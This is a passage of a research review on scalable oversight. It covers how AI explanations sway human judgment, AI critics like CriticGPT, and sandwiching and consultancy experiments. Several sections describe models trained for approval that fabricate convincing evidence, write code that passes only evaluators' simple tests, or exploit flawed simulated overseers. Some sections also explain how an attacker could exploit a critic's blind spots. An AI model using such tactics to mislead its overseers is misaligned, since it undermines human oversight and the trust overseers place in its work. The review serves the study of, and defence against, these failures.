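The almost equal ratings of 4.53 and 4.59 come only from cases in which participants said they had relied on the explanation. Participants who spotted a mistake from their own knowledge may well have given that as their reason instead, which would exclude their ratings. The remaining cases may be largely those in which participants had no way to tell whether the answer was right. Across all ratings, the published figures imply that trust averaged about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a statistically significant but small difference on a seven-point scale.

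Among the ratings based on the explanation, the difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant, but trust may still have differed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so any true difference in the average is probably small. A small average difference could also result from opposite effects that offset each other, such as extra trust in wrong answers about business and reduced trust in wrong answers about history.

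A bigger limitation is that participants never had to accept or reject an answer. They rated how much they trusted the explanation, and a person can find an explanation well argued and still doubt its conclusion. The average of 4.5 is also just above the middle of the scale, which could mean that most people trusted the explanation moderately, or that about half were convinced and the rest were not.

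Nobody answered the questions without the AI either, so the share of correct judgments lost cannot be calculated. Multiple-choice tests usually include plausible wrong options, and some participants might have preferred them anyway, particularly on the hard questions.

### Whether explanations change decisions

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* measured how well high school graduates could judge whether an AI's answers to difficult math and science exam questions were correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, and each saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The wrong answers were the AI's own mistakes. One group of 25 people also saw explanations written to defend every answer, while another group saw only the answers.

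People who saw these explanations accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw no explanation. They made about 8% fewer correct judgments on wrong answers, a difference that could be chance. They also accepted more of the right answers, 74.0% compared with 60.4%. A third group saw the model's full reasoning and accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, almost the same share as people who saw no explanation. A group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9%, though this too could be chance.

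Even without explanations, then, people accepted wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, so an explanation could do little to reduce their ability to tell the two apart. The same could be true of many participants in the study by Fan and colleagues. If so, their similar trust in right and wrong answers would not show that the explanations caused it.

An older experiment provides better evidence of harm. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated how true various statements were, then revised their ratings after feedback from an AI. Some received only a verdict of true or false, and others also received an explanation. Half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

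A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, about 70% of the change came from the verdict. GPT-3 wrote the explanations, and it is far weaker than current models, so explanations from newer models might have a larger effect.

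The claim in Danry and colleagues' title that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones needs some caution, because they measured how far people's ratings moved. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation confirming it can raise their rating only a little, while a deceptive one denying it can lower their rating a lot.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

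People can also accept an explanation without noticing flaws in its reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read an AI's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour shown in a picture was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

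People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who had read a sound explanation. Those who noticed the error averaged 1.99. Noticing an error probably reduced trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have looked harder for errors.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error (40.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording), while their trust stayed the same. These percentages appear to cover both flawed and sound explanations, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms too, so the drop does not necessarily mean that people became worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

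Written reasoning can shift the judgments of AI overseers too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that detailed accounts of an AI's work made some of the five AI overseers they tested reject more correct work. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct work rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The accounts did not make the five overseers miss visible errors.

### How far prior knowledge protects people

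In a study by Fan and colleagues, participants who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers almost as much as those who relied on the explanation (4.47 against 4.53). The two groups differed much more in their trust in right answers. Similarly, participants with a bachelor's degree trusted right answers more than those who had only finished high school (4.94 against 4.63), but both groups trusted wrong answers about equally (4.38 and 4.37). These figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's suggestion that prior knowledge can make people less likely to accept misleading explanations.

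The survey may also have measured knowledge poorly. To report relying on what they knew, participants had to choose an option stating that they were confident in the answer regardless of the explanation. Someone mistakenly sure of a wrong answer could choose it, and a participant who knew that the AI was wrong might instead have said that the explanation was unconvincing.

Feeling knowledgeable is not enough to protect people from deceptive explanations. In the study by Danry and colleagues, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated their knowledge, which the researchers did not test.

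The experiment with exam questions provides stronger evidence that prior knowledge helps. Participants who said they immediately knew an answer had to give it before seeing the AI's. When an explanation defended the AI's answer, these participants judged 76.9% of answers correctly, while those who did not know how to solve the problem judged 51.2% correctly. Without an explanation, the figures were 80.0% and 46.7%. Knowledge made a much larger difference than the explanation did. However, these figures combine right and wrong AI answers, and probably few of the judgments came from people who knew the answer.

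People can also resist a wrong conclusion without finding a flaw in the reasoning, because they already have an opinion. Park and colleagues compared verdicts that matched the moral label in their source dataset with verdicts that contradicted it. When the reasoning contained no planted error, people's agreement averaged 5.86 out of 7 with the matching verdicts and 2.54 with the contradictory ones.

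When people disagreed with a verdict, they mostly became more suspicious of whatever reasoning came with it and did not get much better at judging that reasoning. They reported an error in 82% of self-contradictory explanations when the verdict was wrong by the dataset's standard, compared with 55% when it was right. But they also reported errors in 27% of sound explanations for wrong verdicts, compared with 4% for right ones. The difference between self-contradictory and sound explanations was therefore almost the same, at 55 percentage points for wrong verdicts and 51 for right ones.

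## AI critics that help people find flaws

A critic is an AI model that developers train to point out what may be wrong with an answer, whereas most AI explanations give reasons why the answer is right. The overseer then checks whether each criticism is fair.

Critics are useful if confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Someone might need hours to find a bug in a long program, but only a minute to confirm it once a critic has pointed to the line. But the overseer still depends on the critic, which may miss a flaw, invent one, or have the same weaknesses as the AI that wrote the answer.

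### Training and using a critic

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built an early critic at OpenAI. It criticised short summaries, each of which covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. The training took several rounds:

1. People wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them.
2. People read the model's summaries, marked whether each one had a flaw, and described the flaw. The researchers trained the model to imitate these marks and descriptions too.
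3. People read the model's criticisms and marked which were valid and helpful, and the researchers trained the model to predict those marks.

The finished model could write a summary, estimate whether a summary had a flaw, describe a flaw, and score its own criticisms. When someone reviewed a summary, the model generated eight criticisms, which the reviewer saw ranked from highest score to lowest. Reviewers could adopt a criticism with one click, edit it, ignore it, or add their own. The model always produced criticisms, even for a perfect summary, so reviewers had to reject the bad ones.

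Reviewers with the critic found about 50% more flaws than reviewers without it, in roughly the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but reviewers also found more serious ones. Unaided reviewers criticised 54% of the summaries the model had written, and assisted reviewers criticised 78%.

Those counts could rise because people accept bad criticisms. The researchers therefore had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. Based on the published margins of error, a gap that large would occur about 1% of the time if the critic made no difference.

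The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the reviewers' criticisms. They considered 71% valid when reviewers had the critic and 73% when reviewers worked without it, so reviewers were not accepting the critic's suggestions indiscriminately. But assisted reviewers submitted more criticisms, and the published rates imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

People planted these flaws by hand, which is a weaker test than deliberately searching for flaws the critic overlooks. Even so, assisted reviewers missed 55% of the planted flaws. The averages also do not show how reviewers behaved when the critic's list left out the planted flaw. They might have searched as carefully as they would have alone, or the other criticisms might have distracted them.

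### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic can help only with flaws it can describe. Saunders and colleagues found that a model can be better at recognising poor answers than at describing what is wrong with them.

To measure the difference, they took two answers to the same question and chose the better one in two ways. They first relied on the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. They then relied on the model's written criticisms, after a person had judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was. The gap is:

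*quality of answers chosen by the model's estimates − quality of answers chosen by its written criticisms*

A positive gap suggests that the model's criticisms leave out information it has about flaws. The gap was positive for summaries and did not clearly shrink in larger models. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for adding numbers and for answering questions about a text.

A positive gap does not always mean that the model could have named a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might instead recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes. Either way, overseers may see no convincing criticism of an answer that the model rates as probably flawed. Showing them this rating as well might prompt them to look harder.

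### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, looked for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss bugs, the training will reward buggy code.

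The researchers also used RLHF to train the critic, but they added a first step so that raters would know what it should find:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic wrote several reviews of the altered code, and the same contractor ranked them. The contractor knew about the bug, so a review that missed it was less likely to score well just by sounding thorough.
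3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and then trained the critic to write reviews that the reward model scored highly.
4. When the critic was in use, a search program made it comment on different parts of the code, generated 28 possible reviews and picked one.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

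The researchers tested how people and the critic worked together on natural bugs that an earlier rater had noticed. People with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time. But the assisted reviews were no more complete than those CriticGPT wrote by itself.

That is somewhat surprising, because people had caught all of these bugs before. If the contractors had searched as carefully as they did when working alone, they should have found some bugs that CriticGPT missed. But they started from a review that CriticGPT had already written, and they kept or deleted its comments more often than they added new ones. They may have stopped searching, or deleted enough correct comments to cancel out the new bugs they found.

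The contractors were more useful for filtering out CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT alone produced these much more often than people did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT produced them less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than people working without it.

The critic helped less on harder problems. The researchers gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair of solutions to a competitive programming problem, without running the code. They were less accurate on harder problems, and criticisms from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

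The researchers suspect this was because ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem, while the critic had only one at reviewing each solution. An attacker can also make many attempts and submit the most convincing one, so a critic that reviews it once may be at the same disadvantage.

The CriticGPT results also complicate the idea that models recognise more flaws than they can state. The researchers trained separate models to recognise code with inserted bugs. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. An overseer who relied only on that model's estimate would miss many bugs that a critic could have explained.

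### The trade-off between finding and inventing flaws

The more claims a critic makes, the more likely it is to mention a real bug, but also to invent one. CriticGPT's search program controlled this with a bonus for length:

*score of a review = score from the reward model + bonus × number of passages criticised*

A larger bonus produced longer reviews that missed fewer bugs but contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. Invented bugs can do harm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing these false reports.

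It can be hard to tell how often this happens. In another test, CriticGPT reviewed training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no criticism did so only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real errors, but there was no answer key, so some of the difference could come from raters accepting criticisms that were convincing but false.

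OpenAI later trained a code reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to let this reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They describe the value of a comment with a formula that can be written as:

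*value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F*

A comment is worth showing when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*), where *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is the loss that a correct comment prevents, *V* is the loss from checking it, and *F* is the extra loss from a false alarm.

Suppose that checking a comment takes ten minutes, a false alarm wastes another five, and an ordinary bug would take an hour to fix later. The comment is worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. If the bug could cause damage as bad as losing 50 hours of work, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A setting that suits everyday programming could therefore hide many doubtful warnings that someone looking for sabotage would want to see. Developers can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report more or fewer problems, so a team could use a more sensitive setting for its most important code.

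### Answers that training has made more convincing

The flaws in the tests above were either planted by people or mistakes a model made naturally. A critic may also face answers from a model that training has made better at winning approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied how such training affects the people who check a model's answers. Nobody in the experiment had a critic, so it shows the difficulty a critic would face but not how well one would perform.

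In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

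The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of arguments about similar reading questions. They rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only a few simple cases.

Human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on the reading task with the general reward, by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, and by 14.3 points in programming. The share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators also accepted many more wrong answers:

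| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Drop in correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 41% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 26% |

The last column resembles the share of correct judgments lost, but it compares answers from two versions of a model, not answers from people with and without a tool. These losses are about as large as many of the losses from wrong advice in the medical and fact-checking experiments.

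The evaluators spent at least as much time checking after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation, so this change left people with fewer useful clues. The programming model wrote more tangled code that often passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

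Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only if the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness then improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The increase in wrong answers accepted was also much smaller. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding answers that look right, rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But developers have no answer key for many of the tasks where they most need human oversight.

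Results on planted errors poorly predicted results on this problem. The researchers tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model trained for approval.

### Objections to the approval experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code, reran part of the experiment, and disputed this claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts).

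They found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and learning to sound right was almost the only way to earn more reward. In the programming task, the software cut short about a third of the problems.

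Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made the training more realistic in other ways. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. In another run, they kept the newer model and the other changes but restored the original flaws, showing the model only shortened passages and the reward model none. The model learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as reward rose. The original fall in accuracy may therefore have depended partly on the older model.

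According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately because real evaluators cannot read everything. But the original paper did not mention it. The rerun covered only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study, so it does not show whether people would accept more of the corrected model's remaining wrong answers.

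The dispute is mostly about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Whatever the cause, the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, and an attacker could train a model this way on purpose.

### Simulated overseers with known flaws

An experiment based on the party game Codenames tested critics against a model that researchers rewarded for misleading its overseer. The overseers were short computer programs, which let the researchers give them specific flaws.

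In each game, a language model saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad word. The clue's true score was the number of good words the program guessed. The overseer did not see this score and had to judge the clue by comparing words.

A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words. A biased overseer considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue. The model earned extra reward for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would.

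The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, the model had to list the words its clue was aimed at, and the overseer checked whether the program would guess them all. In the other, a critic also made three claims, each of which said that a particular bad word was closer to the clue than one of the listed words. The overseer then had to check only those claims. The average true scores were:

| Overseer | No help | List of target words | List and critic |
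|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

With the critic, the negligent overseer did as well as the flawless one. This follows from the design, since the critic took over the search that the negligent overseer did badly. But the critic barely helped the biased overseer, who could still reject a correct criticism.

The difference was larger when the researchers replaced the language model with a program that searched many possible clues. With a critic, the true score was 3.07 under a negligent overseer and 1.16 under a biased one.

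Human evaluators probably have both problems. Those who tried only a few simple test cases in the programming task were like the negligent overseer, and a critic that supplied a harder test case could have helped them. Those who found made-up statistics persuasive were more like the biased overseer, and might have dismissed a correct criticism.

The game was easier for critics than real oversight would be. The researchers did not reward the critic for misleading anyone. Each of its claims was also a single comparison that the overseer could check, whereas a false claim about a large program can take hours to disprove.

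### When the critic misses a flaw

If a critic does not mention a flaw, the overseer may stop looking for it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review. Developers with the AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems than developers without it, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

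On average, the AI's review did not stop developers from finding serious problems. But developers could have found more of the problems the review mentioned and fewer of those it missed, and the average would not show this.

A made-up example shows how large the hidden loss could be. Suppose a reviewer finds 40% of serious flaws alone and a critic finds 60%. If the reviewer accepts all the critic's findings but then catches only 10% of the remaining flaws, together they find 64%, which looks like a big improvement. But an attacker who knows which flaws the critic misses can use them to cut the chance of being caught from 40% to 10%. By the measure used here, that is a 75% loss, which most people would call a catastrophic failure.

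AI critics can miss many errors even when they write long reviews. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two AI models on research papers with 145 planted errors. The models caught only a small fraction, although a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. Neither model was among the most capable available, and stronger ones would probably catch more.

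Recent studies of AI critics in real workplaces mostly measure how people use the feedback and how their work changes, not how the critics handle adversarial input. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) examined how developers at a Swedish company viewed and used two AI review assistants. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at a 2025 AI conference in which AI feedback made human reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but reported that some were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to complete.

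These results suggest that reviewers find critics useful despite the extra work. They do not show how often reviewers overlook a serious flaw because the critic did not mention it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. They also report an encouraging drop in the number of code changes that needed later bug fixes, but this measure counts only the bugs that someone noticed.

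### When the critic resembles the author

Some flaws are hard for a critic to find because the critic shares the weaknesses of the model that made them. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, uses the same underlying model that writes the code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for this problem by comparing comments on AI-written and human-written code. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on AI-written changes and 53% of comments on human-written ones. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But a bug that both the author and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so it cannot affect either percentage.

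They also tested how many known bugs the reviewer found with less computing power. Its performance dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. That could be an early sign that the reviewer shares weaknesses with the AI that wrote the code, though the two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty. The bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so this test could not reveal bugs that every version of the reviewer misses.

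Using a different model as the critic should help. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of AI-labelled data, got better results when one model criticised another's work than when a model criticised its own. It cites research showing that models tend to favour their own outputs. But this is only a partial solution, because Shi and colleagues found that models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

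Training could also reward both the critic and the author when the overseer approves the answer. The critic might then leave out a flaw that it could have described, and making it more capable would not solve the problem. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the critic for valid criticisms, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, or by having a second AI argue against the first. They can also insert bugs into the author's code and check whether the critic reports them, although this tests only the kinds of bugs that people think to insert.

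## People questioning an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong

A critic gives the overseer a list of possible flaws to check. An overseer can also question an AI directly and decide from its replies whether to believe its answer. Almost any chatbot allows this, so researchers use it as a simple starting point for studying scalable oversight.

### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are hard to test on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody can tell whether the method worked. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with an experimental design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task that experts can do, but that neither the model alone nor an unaided layperson can do reliably. Laypeople then try to get good answers out of the model without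 expert help, and experts score the results at the end.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would then grade the advice they got. The laypeople are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable AI, except that doctors can check how they did.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions with known answers instead of experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects such as law and sociology, and the other from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per story question, too little time to read the story. Four people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it.

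People working alone answered 57.2% of the exam questions and 48.6% of the story questions correctly. The best version of the model scored 65.6% and 66.9% by itself. People who could chat with the model scored 75.4% and 76.8%, well above either alone but below the estimated 90% and 93.5% for experts.

The participants knew the model was unreliable, and they developed ways of questioning it. They asked for facts and definitions before the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. They often restarted the conversation, because the model tended to stick to its mistakes, and then asked whether each option was true or false. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check them.

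However, the four participants could be overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct only 81% of the time.

The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. From each group of five, they excluded one person who had done far better than the others without the model. Bowman and colleagues did not think chatting with a model would be enough on its own to oversee more capable systems.

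### What people knew and the model did not

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the gain on exam questions may have required no skill at judging the model. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they did not.

Their evidence comes from the original chat transcripts. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the original team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. It did not appear for the story questions, where people could not have known the answers in advance.

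This does not prove that questioning the model was useless, because a difficult question would lead to both a longer conversation and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. If people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and the model is right on a share *m* of the rest, then:

*accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m*

Each exam question had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, which is what the participants scored without the model. The model also got 57.2% right when the researchers asked it each question directly. If people used the model's answers for the questions they could not answer, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with its help. The match is partly luck, because the model would probably do worse on questions that people find hard.

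If the model is as accurate on the questions people know as on the others, this strategy beats the model alone by *k* × (1 − *m*). That was about 18 percentage points here, but it would be two points with a model that was right 95% of the time. There would be no gain if the model correctly answered every question its users knew.

### Chatting with GPT-3.5

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI adviser's errors were natural, but the researchers selected the questions so that it was right on 75% of them. They told participants that it was usually but not always right.

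In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them, and answered again. They could not search the web. Their instructions included the questioning techniques from the earlier study. Half of the participants also read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before chatting.

After the chat, participants were right 69% of the time without the two arguments and 73% with them. If they had copied GPT-3.5's original answers, they would have scored 75%.

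*Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, reports how participants did on questions that GPT-3.5 originally got wrong. Each participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. Before the chat, participants were right on 55% of all questions. If they would have been right equally often on these questions alone, the chat reduced their correct answers by about 32%.

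GPT-3.5 also made some of these successes easy. In 20 of the 72 cases, it gave the right answer during the chat after getting the question wrong earlier. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from several replies, or did both.

Participants who read arguments for both answers did significantly better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and there was no sign that they did worse on the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But the result fits the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations for both sides also prevented harm.

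### Researching GPT-4's answers online

The second experiment gave people much more time and an independent source of information. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions in these steps:

1. They estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then revised their estimate.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using chatbots.
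4. They gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The questions made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied far more than those of people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than anyone who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50.0% and 58.3%.

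That difference suggests that many people were following GPT-4, since they would all have scored exactly 75% if everyone had copied it. The difference also illustrates the problem with overseers who share a tool.

The researchers plot accuracy on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong without stating the values, but the overall score allows a rough estimate. If participants without the research questions were right 85% of the time when GPT-4 was right, they must have been right about 41% of the time when it was wrong. If they were right 90% of the time when GPT-4 was right, that falls to about 26%. Compared with the 73% achieved with web search alone, that would be a loss of 44% to 64% of correct judgments. The true loss could be smaller, because questions that GPT-4 gets wrong may also be harder for people.

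Poor guidance probably explains part of the null result. GPT-4 itself suggested the research questions people could use to check its answers. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants with this guidance were less persuaded by GPT-4's correct answers but just as persuaded by its wrong ones.

The guidance may even have lowered accuracy at first. Among the first 67 participants, those who received it were right 72% of the time, against 74% for those who did not, a statistically significant difference. For the other 39, the researchers changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The difference disappeared, but with so few participants it is unclear whether the changes were the reason.

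### How checking an answer can make people more confident in it

On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer when they read it, and more confident still after researching it. This happened with and without the guidance, and also when the researchers paid for correct answers. Participants moved more towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, so they were not completely insensitive to its mistakes.

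People can reasonably become more confident after looking for a mistake and not finding one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers. Someone who finds no problem should be about 83% confident. But people who find the mistake should lose almost all their confidence, so *average* confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 50%. In the experiment it rose, so participants must have given too much weight to weak supporting evidence, unless the web pages they found were misleading.

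Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. It could work like this:

1. **The first answer creates a belief.** People know that the adviser is usually right, so they start their research expecting to confirm its answer.
2. **The answer suggests what to search for.** Its reasoning mentions particular legal rules or medical conditions, and a non-expert has few other ideas about what to look up.
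3. **Partial support counts as confirmation.** The facts in the reasoning may be accurate even though it leaves out the one that decides the question.
4. **Finding no contradiction counts as further support.** People may never have looked where the contradiction was.

Participants' accounts fit this pattern. One accepted GPT-4's wrong answer to a question about hearsay, a type of evidence that courts often exclude. The participant found several exceptions that seemed to allow the evidence and wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another could not work out a legal question and accepted the AI's answer because it was usually right.

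The second step is the least certain, because the researchers did not test whether seeing GPT-4's answer changed what people searched for. That would require comparing the searches of people who saw the answer with those of people who did not.

Participants had to give their own estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, but this form of cognitive forcing does little to protect people who know almost nothing about the subject. It might help more if they did their research first.

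### Comparing people with plain deference

Plain deference means accepting whatever the model says, which costs no human effort. The table compares it with the results of both studies.

| Task | People without AI | Model alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, with chat | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Story questions, with chat | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with chat | 55% | 75% | 69% |
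| The same, plus arguments for both answers | 55% | 75% | 73% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, with web research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| The same, plus suggested research questions | 73% | 75% | 73% |

Many experiments use a baseline that is easier to beat than open consultancy. The researchers assign the adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is right half of the time, so someone who always agrees with the adviser scores only 50%. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so agreeing with a capable model produces a high score. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model.

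They also stress that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and are weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The participants were not experts, the advisers were models from 2023, and every question had two possible answers.

Always accepting the model's answer is hard to beat on average accuracy, but it fails whenever the model is wrong. Participants who chatted with GPT-3.5 did better in those cases. The published figures imply that they correctly answered about 82% of the questions it got right and 37.5% of those it got wrong. At those rates, they would be more accurate overall than someone who always deferred if the adviser were right less than about 68% of the time.

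### If an adversary chooses the errors

That calculation assumes an adversary's errors would be as easy to catch as GPT-3.5's natural ones, which is unlikely. Most of participants' successes depended on GPT-3.5 giving the right answer during the chat, contradicting itself or revealing useful information. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deception or consistently mistaken.

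Their advisers were not trained to be persuasive either. *Open consultancy*, a 2024 essay by Fabien Roger, proposes training the AI to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible, which would be a harder test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even without an adversary, optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining mistakes in AI-generated research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

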